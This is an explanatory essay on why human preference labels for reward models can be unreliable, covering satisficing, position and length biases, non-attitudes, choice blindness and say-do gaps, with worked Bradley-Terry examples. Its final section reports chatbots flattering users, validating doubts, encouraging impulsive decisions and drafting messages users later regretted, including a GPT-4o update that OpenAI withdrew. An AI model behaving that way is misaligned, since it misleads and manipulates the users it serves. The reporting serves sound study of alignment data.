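They also trained BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout and tested it on labels from all five. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels did worst, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2% against 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, it came fourth of five on balanced accuracy but first on another measure. So the layout affected the trained models, but the ranking of the layouts varied with the task and the measure.

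Labels can also drift during a session. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises a 2024 study in which workers became slightly less likely to flag posts as hateful or offensive as they went on. Fatigue could explain this if not flagging a post is the easier answer. But one very hateful post can make the next few look mild, and workers may also have been learning what to flag. Eckman and colleagues note that the design could not separate these explanations.

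In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly varied how much effort it took to correct an error. They asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They told participants that an AI had extracted each figure, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

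Workers who had to type in a value rejected fewer figures, as the theory predicts. Their accuracy was if anything slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra effort discouraged them from rejecting correct figures as well as wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. This again suggests that motivating workers helps little, although the bonus was only 75 pence and the workers may already have been trying hard.

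Many of the mistakes came from misunderstanding. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the definitions. In one case, 79% of workers rejected a correct figure. Workers saying yes out of habit would have accepted it, and only about half of those clicking at random would have rejected it. Most of them must have misunderstood the rule, and more effort would have helped only if it led them to understand it.

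The time a worker took was only weakly correlated with accuracy (below 0.04), although slower workers were more accurate once Beck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. *ResponseRank* (2025) found a similarly weak relation in preference data, with a correlation of −0.08 between response time and strength of preference for the typical rater. A fast label may reflect either too little thought or an easy choice. Most preference datasets do not record response times, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

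### Position and length in pairwise comparisons

Choosing by position is the easiest shortcut to detect in a pairwise comparison, because a developer can show the same pair in both orders. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this test for satisficing.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models that act as judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares such judges with human raters in several languages. When the judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, they chose the first response both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), by contrast, three models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. People chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but this is good evidence that they had no such bias only if they saw the responses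 in the same shuffled order as the models. A model may prefer one position for reasons other than saving effort, but the effect on the labels is the same.

Length is harder to test, since a longer response may be better. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Hindi was an exception, because the human raters for Hindi favoured longer responses especially often. One can't tell whether those raters were taking a shortcut or wanted the extra detail without knowing how carefully they read.

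Some chatbot raters read carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who scored a response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, although the response only repeated the user's prompt. Of the 44 cases they examined in which a rater gave identical material very different scores, they attributed only four to this kind of confusion about the task. They also found inconsistent ratings from people who had passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

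### What shortcuts do to the scores

The damage to a reward model depends on whether the shortcuts are random or follow a cue. Suppose that a careful rater would prefer A, the short response that finds the mistake in the code, with probability 0.80. Let s be the share of answers that come from shortcuts, and c the chance that a shortcut leads to A. Then

observed rate for A = (1 − s) × 0.80 + s × c

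Suppose careful answers favour response A over B 80% of the time, but 30% of all answers are given with too little thought. Let c be the share of these low-effort answers that choose A. The careful answers contribute 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, to the observed rate P at which A is chosen. If the low-effort answers are coin flips, c is 0.5 and P is 0.56 + 0.15, or 0.71. If they always go to B because it is longer, c is 0 and P is 0.56. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the fitted score difference between A and B is the log-odds of P, log(P / (1 − P)).

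| How people answer | Observed rate for A | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| All carefully | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 30% flip a coin | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 30% choose the longer response | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 37.5% choose the longer response | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% choose the longer response | 0.40 | −0.41 |

Random answers shrink A's lead but can't reverse it, because A's observed rate stays above one half as long as anyone answers carefully. Choices based on length reverse the order once they exceed 37.5% of answers, a point at which most people are still reading carefully and most of those prefer A.

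Coin flips still do some harm, because they shrink large differences more than small ones. Suppose careful raters would prefer A to a disastrous third response 99% of the time, a lead of 4.60. With 30% coin flips, the observed rate is 0.843 and the fitted lead is only 1.68. A's lead over the disastrous response should be more than three times its lead over B, but the fitted lead is less than twice as large. Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

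The shrinkage will also be uneven if people satisfice more on difficult material. If raters answer by coin flip 10% of the time on easy prompts and 50% of the time on hard ones, the same careful preference of 0.80 produces a lead of 1.21 on the easy prompts and 0.62 on the hard ones. The policy would then gain about half as much from a better answer on the hard prompts.

When labellers' shortcuts follow a cue, such as length, the reward model learns to reward that cue. If labellers choose between two equally good responses by coin flip, the reward model scores them equally. But if 30% of answers go to the longer response by default and the rest are coin flips, the longer one wins 65% of the time and scores 0.62 higher for its length alone. With τ = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either response would then write the longer one almost 500 times as often. A habit of choosing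 the response on the left does less harm, because developers can shuffle the sides.

The 30% is only an illustration, and real rates are hard to find. If some of Gallup's respondents always chose the last option and everyone else ignored the order, the average shift of 2.19 points would mean that about 2% did so. But choosing between two phrases on the telephone is much easier than comparing two long responses about code. Reversing the order also can't detect people who choose at random or by length, since the order doesn't affect how often they choose each option.

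The judgement a developer could hope to recover from a label depends on the type of satisficing. A weak satisficer has formed a judgement, which may rest on one paragraph of each response, so the developer has to choose whether to estimate that judgement or the considered one the rater would have reached by reading on. A strong satisficer has formed no judgement, so the developer can only try to estimate the considered one. The click is no evidence of what that judgement would have been, so the developer has to use other people's labels or ask the same rater to read the pair properly.

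## When the rater had no settled judgement

A rater can read a response carefully and still form no definite judgement of it. Someone scoring a chatbot's reply to "Hello", for example, may have no view of it but still has to enter a number. Survey researchers call an answer from a person with no opinion a *non-attitude*, and they have disagreed for sixty years about how common non-attitudes are. The main sign of one is that the person answers differently when asked again, but people also do that for other reasons.

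### Why people change their answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared the answers that the same American voters gave to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds gradually, there should have been less agreement over the longer gap. Converse inferred that a minority held firm opinions on the question and that most of the others answered more or less at random.

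In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen reanalysed the interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. If everyone has a fixed opinion and vague questions add error to each answer, a person's answers in different interviews will agree poorly, and the agreement will be just as low after four years as after two. After Achen estimated and removed this error, the remaining opinions were almost perfectly stable. Well-informed people's answers were also nearly as erratic as everyone else's, which suggested that the questions were at fault.

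Agreement rates alone can't distinguish people who have no settled judgement from people who express a stable one inconsistently. A rate of 65% between two interviews would follow if 30% of people had firm opinions and the other 70% flipped coins, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. It would also follow if everyone had a stable leaning and expressed it 77% of the time, since 0.77² + 0.23² is about 0.65. When the two sides are evenly matched, a third interview doesn't help, because under both accounts 47.5% of people would give the same answer all three times. A fourth begins to separate the accounts, with 39% giving the same answer every time under the first and 36% under the second, but as Ghafouri and colleagues note, preference datasets rarely ask one person to rate the same output even twice.

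In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on a broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and with enough questions they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. If people had answered purely at random, their averages would not have been stable, so they must have had real leanings. But they need not have had an opinion on every question. Someone who generally distrusts government may have no view on who should supply electricity.

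For reward modelling, raters' general leanings may be enough. Training averages over thousands of pairs, so if raters tend to favour clear explanations, the reward model can learn this even when many individual labels are close to random.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations, some favouring each side, rather than a single opinion that a question could retrieve, and that they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. When they asked people what they had been thinking about, many mentioned points on both sides, and those with more mixed thoughts gave less stable answers.

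The accounts differ in what they predict when a rater scores the same response again and again.

| Account | Pattern over repeated ratings | What the average of many repeats recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Converse: many people have no opinion | Some raters never change, while others' scores are unrelated from one occasion to the next | Nothing, for the raters with no opinion |
| Achen: stable opinions, measured with error | Each rater's scores scatter around a fixed point, with small changes commoner than large ones | That fixed point |
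| Zaller and Feldman: a sample of considerations | Scores given close together are similar, and they move when something new comes to mind | The rater's balance of considerations, in that setting |

If Achen is right about a rater, the rater has a formed judgement, and a few repeated labels will get close to it. If Converse is right, the rater never formed one, so no correction method can recover it. On Zaller and Feldman's account, guidelines that open with a warning about dangerous advice will bring safety to mind, and guidelines that open with a frustrated user will bring helpfulness to mind. Each version would produce a different average, and the developer has to decide which one the reward model should learn.

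### Preferences put together on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often have no ranking in mind until asked for one, and that how they are asked helps determine it. In Slovic's experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people tended to choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize. But when asked to price each gamble, many of the same people put a higher price on the second, probably because naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

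Raters might do something similar. A person who has to choose between a warm reply and a thorough one might pick the warm one, but give the thorough one a higher score when rating each out of 100. Neither answer would be a mistake, so the idea of a considered judgement is incomplete until the developer also specifies whether the rater should answer with a choice or a score.

In a sense every preference label is constructed, since the rater has never seen these two responses before. The practical question is whether the rater would construct the same preference again. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating raters the same way when they have no preference at all, or when their choice depends on the wording or the order of presentation.

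### Offering a way out

The obvious remedy for non-attitudes is a "don't know" button. If people without opinions would take it, the remaining answers should be better.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested whether a no-opinion option screens out people who have no opinion. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* reports nine experiments in three household surveys, in which only some respondents were offered the option. People with less education and those who put little effort into the interview were the most likely to choose it. Respondents also chose it more often on questions late in the survey, and when they could answer in secret rather than aloud. This pattern looks more like satisficing than a real lack of opinion. More tellingly, leaving out the option did not make answers less consistent over time, although it should have if the option had been removing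 people who would otherwise answer at random. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option can lose opinions that people would have reported with a little more work.

When a labelling test offered "don't know" as an answer, under 3% chose it. This may be because nearly everyone had a judgement, or because paid workers avoid an answer that might look like shirking, but we can't tell which from the figure.

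Ghafouri and colleagues still recommend an "unsure" option. They suggest that developers track how often raters use it, without penalising them, because frequent use can be a sign of ambiguous items or unclear criteria. Judging by the household surveys, though, heavy use late in a session could just as well mean that the raters were tired.

A tie is different from "don't know" because a rater who marks two responses as equal has compared them and is reporting the result. Raters use ties when the option is available. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, and 148 of the 821 judgements kept after quality checks were "about the same".

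### Erratic scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two collections of ratings. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but never showed participants the number.

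The second comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle anchored the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking anchored the top.

In each dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

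Both headline rates need care. For PRISM, a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found a much higher rate, 54.9%, in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants usually rated several different responses to one prompt, so a search that matched prompts alone would pick up many pairs that deserved different scores. That may explain the gap, but until somebody confirms it, the PRISM rate is uncertain.

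The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Yet the figure of 240 counts every difference of 15 points or more, including about 106 in the direction they expected. Some of the similar prompts may also have been written to differ, since Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each seed prompt at eleven levels of harm.

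A stricter count in the same paper is more informative. It includes only differences of more than 30 points on equivalent pairs (47 cases) and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the other pairs (31 cases). Together these are 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%.

Even the equivalent pairs are open to argument. Two prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to surface wording, but one prompt was about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other was about maximising power output. Raters gave the first an average of 79.6 and the second 64.7, so as a group they saw a difference that the researchers did not. A reasonable reading of the two requests could well explain a gap of 15 points, but a gap of 100 is much harder to defend.

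### How the repeated cases were sorted

The clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers sorted the pairs into four types.

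| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words | 91, 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's remark about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

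They sorted each case by the type of content, the quality of the response, the spread of the scores, whether different standards could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They called a case a non-attitude if they could imagine no such preference, as with a greeting, and a constructed preference if they could see two reasonable ways to judge the response. For instance, the neutral answer about Kanye West could be seen as either balanced or evasive.

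Ghafouri and colleagues report that content type strongly predicted the classification, with all 18 greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes. This is weak support for the scheme, because they used content type to help classify the cases. The scores look similar across the two main types, with an average difference of 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce identical scores.

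The 57% share of non-attitudes also does not measure how common they are in ratings generally. The analysis included only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it excluded people who gave a greeting the same score twice.

### One greeting, three scores

One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no plausible preference could explain scores across the whole scale for such a minimal message.

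A more ordinary explanation is that the rater may have been comparing the response with different alternatives each time. In the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated up to four responses from different models together. The same greeting might be the best of four on one occasion and the dullest on another, and a rater who used the slider to spread the responses out would give it very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues required the prompt, response and model to match, but not the competing responses.

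The slider could also have contributed. Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attribute the one at 50 to people who didn't move the slider. Two of the three scores for the greeting fall on these spikes. Four of the nine repeated cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples include a score of exactly 50. A rater who didn't move the slider may have had no opinion, but may equally have skipped the item or thought the response was average.

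Neither explanation accounts for everything. The accurate answer about geocaching scored 89 and 15, and it's hard to see how even strong competition would lower a correct answer's score to 15. But the comparison-set explanation is easy to check, because the dataset records which responses appeared together. If the greeting kept its rank among its competitors while its score varied, a reward model trained on comparisons would have learned nothing wrong from that rater.

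### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. This is more worrying than random inconsistency, which would mostly average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points lower than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

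The measure behind this finding has nothing to do with repeated items, since no PluriHarms rater saw the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same rater's scores in random groups of equal size

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The idea is that someone with a settled view of privacy will score privacy prompts alike. But a theme can contain both mild and serious prompts, so a rater who carefully tells them apart gets a higher ratio than one who marks them all as very harmful.

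The scale's upper limit of 100 could produce the link with harshness by itself. For example, two raters might score three everyday prompts and three serious ones. They rank the prompts in the same order and never waver, but the second rater scores each prompt 30 points more harshly, capped at 100.

| | Everyday prompts | Serious prompts | Average score | Ratio, everyday | Ratio, serious | Average ratio |
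|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 75, 90 | 47.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Harsh rater | 40, 50, 60 | 90, 100, 100 | 73.3 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The harsh rater looks more consistent only because ratings can't go above the top of the scale. Dividing by the rater's own general variance doesn't correct for this, because the limit reduces variance much more on the serious prompts than across the whole set. The bottom of the scale makes lenient raters look consistent on harmless themes, so the overall result depends on which themes the dataset contains. In PluriHarms, several prompts had average ratings of around 80 or more. The variance of the ratio was also over four times as large between themes as between raters (0.036 and 0.008), which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the prompts.

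Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who moves the slider at random averages about 50, which looks lenient on a prompt that attentive raters score at 80 but harsh on one they score at 6. Comparing the two groups of raters on harmless prompts would therefore help to separate careless raters from lenient ones, who should score lower throughout.

The distinction matters because Ghafouri and colleagues discuss filtering out inconsistent raters. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, and that more educated and more liberal people gave lower ones. If the lenient raters sincerely hold their view and get a worse ratio because of it, filtering them out as quality control would remove that view from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits of this kind predicted the ratio poorly, so filtering would probably not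 single out one demographic group, but it could still single out raters who share an opinion.

Filtering also changes average ratings less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a shift of over 13 points, but 13.19 is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also say in their abstract that filtering reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Those 28 changes come to 18.7% of the 150 prompts, so the published figure seems to combine both sets of changes. Filtering out the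 inconsistent raters changed the verdict on only 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

Some of those 17 might have changed anyway. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, on which small panels often disagree. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, two panels of five drawn from the same population will disagree 48% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts differ between two random halves of the raters, which would be the natural baseline. They say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

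### Defending a choice one did not make

Another kind of evidence comes from *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped what one chose for something else. In the original experiments, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenters then handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for liking a face they had rejected.

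Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their preference labels are swapped. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one in each, and then justified the choice on a second page. Four times per person, the second page showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

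In one example, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The rater chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The second page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the rater had chosen, so the original label was the rater's own, and in an ordinary project it would have gone into the dataset unchanged. The 91% rate of undetected swaps therefore doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are meaningless, nor does it measure how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Wu separately tests what happens when labels really are reversed.

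The result also has more than one explanation. The second page showed one response with no letter and no alternative beside it, so people could notice the swap only if they remembered which of two unfamiliar texts they had just preferred. A rater can compare two paragraphs carefully and forget them a moment later. Some people may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards although they had not objected to any swap. Some of the written reasons also matched the response that the person had originally chosen, which suggests that some of the original judgement remained.

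Wu replies that silent awareness makes no difference, because a rating platform records only labels. This would be a good reply if the platform took its label from the second page. As long as it records the first click, a rater who later fails to object does not corrupt the data.

The experiment does undermine the use of a sensible written justification, like those Nvidia's raters had to write, as proof of a settled judgement. Wu found that reasons for swapped choices were indistinguishable in length and timing from reasons for real ones. The experiment also suggests that raters would not notice if a software fault showed them the wrong choice.

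A better way to test whether the original preference was settled would be to show people the same pair side by side again and ask them to choose. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, which hints that many of these preferences were weak. But that figure compares different people's choices, and two raters can disagree even when each has a firm opinion.

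### When raters see the same pair again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a direct test in which ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better".

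The 68% figure is more impressive than it looks next to the 50% expected from a coin flip. Raters had five options, including a tie, and switching to the tie counted as a change. A rater choosing at random would therefore favour the original response again only 40% of the time.

The difference between strong and slight preferences is consistent with people having real judgements and reporting them with some error, because a small error can overturn a slight preference but not a strong one. It doesn't rule out non-attitudes, since people with no opinion may tend to choose "slightly better". The tie option also affects the comparison, because a slight preference is one step from a tie and a strong preference is two. With so few judgements from ten people, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. The project nevertheless acted on the gap by using only the strong preferences for its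 reward model. That is a defensible way to get cleaner labels, but it discards the pairs from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions.

In another test, raters' scores hardly changed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs a second time, with the responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. Across the 24 repeats, the scores matched exactly 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point.

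These people were judging similarity, which may be easier to judge consistently than quality and shouldn't depend much on the order of the two items. They also gave both answers in one sitting, so some may have remembered the first. If Zaller and Feldman are right, the same considerations would still have been in their minds. Both memory and mood can change over three days, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

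Qiu and colleagues also found that raters who are consistent with themselves can disagree with one another. Raters repeated their own answers exactly most often when judging similarity of meaning, but this was also where they agreed least with each other, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The repeats suggest that most raters had a settled judgement and that they differed over what counts as the same meaning. A developer who saw only the disagreement might have assumed that they had no settled judgement.

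Distinguishing these cases takes more repeats than either project collected. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat, and preferably in a separate session. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Each repeat should also show the same competing responses, or a change in the comparison will again look like a change of mind.

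## When what people say and what they do come apart

A person can give the same careful answer every time and still not act on it. An amateur writer might say, after some thought, that the best feedback on a short story is frank criticism, and then spend every evening with a chatbot that praises the stories. Social scientists call this mismatch between what people say and what they do a *say-do gap*. It differs from satisficing, which comes from too little effort. The writer thought about the answer and meant it, so asking for more care wouldn't close the gap.

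### The classic evidence

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, and he expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away often, but only one of 251 did. Six months later he wrote to ask them all whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

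LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but it has several weaknesses. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk. The letter asked about a whole ethnic group, whereas the staff met one personable couple, often with a white companion. And because nearly everyone served the couple, the study can't show whether the places that sent hostile replies treated the couple worse than the others did.

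Dockery and Bedeian argue in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989) that most readers have misunderstood LaPiere's study. LaPiere defined an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so on their reading the study showed that the questionnaire had failed to measure attitudes, not that the respondents were hypocrites.

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that the owners need not have been inconsistent. Refusing guests by letter is easier than refusing two people standing in the lobby, so a mildly prejudiced owner will do the first but not the second. An owner would be inconsistent if he welcamed Chinese guests by letter and then turned them away in person. Similarly, a user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-down but keeps using the chatbot isn't necessarily confused, since switching to another chatbot takes more effort than clicking a button.

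Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people and correlated the two. Allan Wicker reviewed such studies in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30. He concluded that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related" to behaviour than closely related to it (quoted in Frymier and Nadler, 2017, *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*).

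That was too pessimistic. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38. If attitudes and behaviour both follow a normal curve, about 62% of people are on the same side of the average for both, compared with 50% by chance. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found a correlation of 0.41 for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was weaker for harder acts and under stronger pressure, as Campbell's argument would suggest.

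Even these averages are hard to interpret. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and people may adjust those reports to seem consistent. Random error has the opposite effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the attitude measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the attitude measure has a reliability of 0.7, and a single observed act, which depends on many passing circumstances, has a reliability of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.38 would imply a true correlation of 0.64. A developer who compared single labels with single outcomes would similarly underestimate how strongly the two are related.

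### Matching the question to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained many of the weak correlations more simply, arguing that researchers had asked about one thing and observed another. *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) describes attitudes and acts by their *target*, *action*, *context* and *time*. Under the *compatibility principle*, an answer predicts an act well when the two match on these four elements. Ajzen and Fishbein's review found strong relations only where at least the target and the action corresponded closely. In LaPiere's study the targets differed, because his letter was about an ethnic group and not about the couple.

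In *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation* (1979), Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked 244 women about their attitudes, and two years later asked the women whether they had used the contraceptive pill.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

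The last question is close to a question about the women's plans, so its success isn't surprising. But anyone who had asked only about birth control in general would have concluded that attitudes were almost unrelated to behaviour.

What people say and what they do can differ even when the question matches the act, because people don't have to act on their answers. Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for cases where people say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. James Murphy, Geoffrey Allen and colleagues pooled 28 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. At that ratio, a person who would actually pay $20 says $27. A few studies found far larger ratios.

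This kind of gap harms a reward model when people overstate some values more than others. If they overstate every value by 35%, their ranking stays the same. But suppose frank criticism is worth 10 to our writer and praise is worth 12, and the writer overstates the value of criticism by 60%, because it sounds admirable, and the value of praise by only 10%. The stated values are then 16 and 13.2, which reverses the order.

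### What a rater does

In a rating project, labelling is itself an act, since the rater chooses a response and gets paid for it. But it is rarely the act that developers care about, because a hired rater usually never has to live with the response. For example, developers may want to know which reply would best serve a user who asks whether to confront a colleague for taking credit for shared work, but the rater who chooses between the replies usually won't have to deal with that colleague.

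| Element | Hired rater's label | User's thumbs-up | What the developers want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One reply compared with another | One reply, or the whole conversation | The advice in the reply |
| Action | Choosing the better reply | Approving of the reply | Following the advice |
| Context | A stranger's problem, as paid work | The user's own problem | The user's own problem |
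| Time | On first reading | Usually on first reading | Weeks later |

The rater's label differs from the outcome on at least three of the four elements, so the compatibility principle predicts a weak relation between them even if every rater is honest and careful. Kraus also found that attitudes predict behaviour better when they rest on direct experience, which the rater doesn't have.

Developers can narrow the gap a little by changing the question. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters read four replies to a post that asked for advice. One task was to imagine the person following each reply's advice for the next few months and rank the replies by long-run benefit. This question comes closer to the real outcome because it asks about acting on the advice and about a longer period, but the raters are still forecasting and will never learn what happened.

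Users sometimes learn what happened after they followed an AI's advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Developers could therefore ask users how the advice worked out, although these findings again rely on people's own reports of what they did.

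### Thumbs-up now, regret later

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined how users of the chatbot Claude rated conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. They used an automated classifier to look for signs of this in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one typical pattern, the chatbot wrote romantic messages that the user sent unchanged.

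Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received thumbs-up more often than average. But the rate was well below average when the transcript suggested that a user had acted against their values. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The data are consistent with people approving of a ready-made message and changing their minds once they have sent it, but they don't establish this. The two rates come from different conversations rather than from the same users before and after sending. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and the low approval rate is partly a result of the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret as a sign of harm. Users who regretted a message but never went back to tell Claude would still count as satisfied.

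More troublingly, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs during the conversation gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Waiting for a later judgement helps only if the person finds out what went wrong, and most of these users kept their false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether a reward model favoured the same kinds of replies as the users. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful replies, they selected the best of up to 32 candidates using a model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. This did not change the share of harmful replies much. So this reward model didn't simply reproduce the slant in users' ratings, but it did little to correct it either.

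On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

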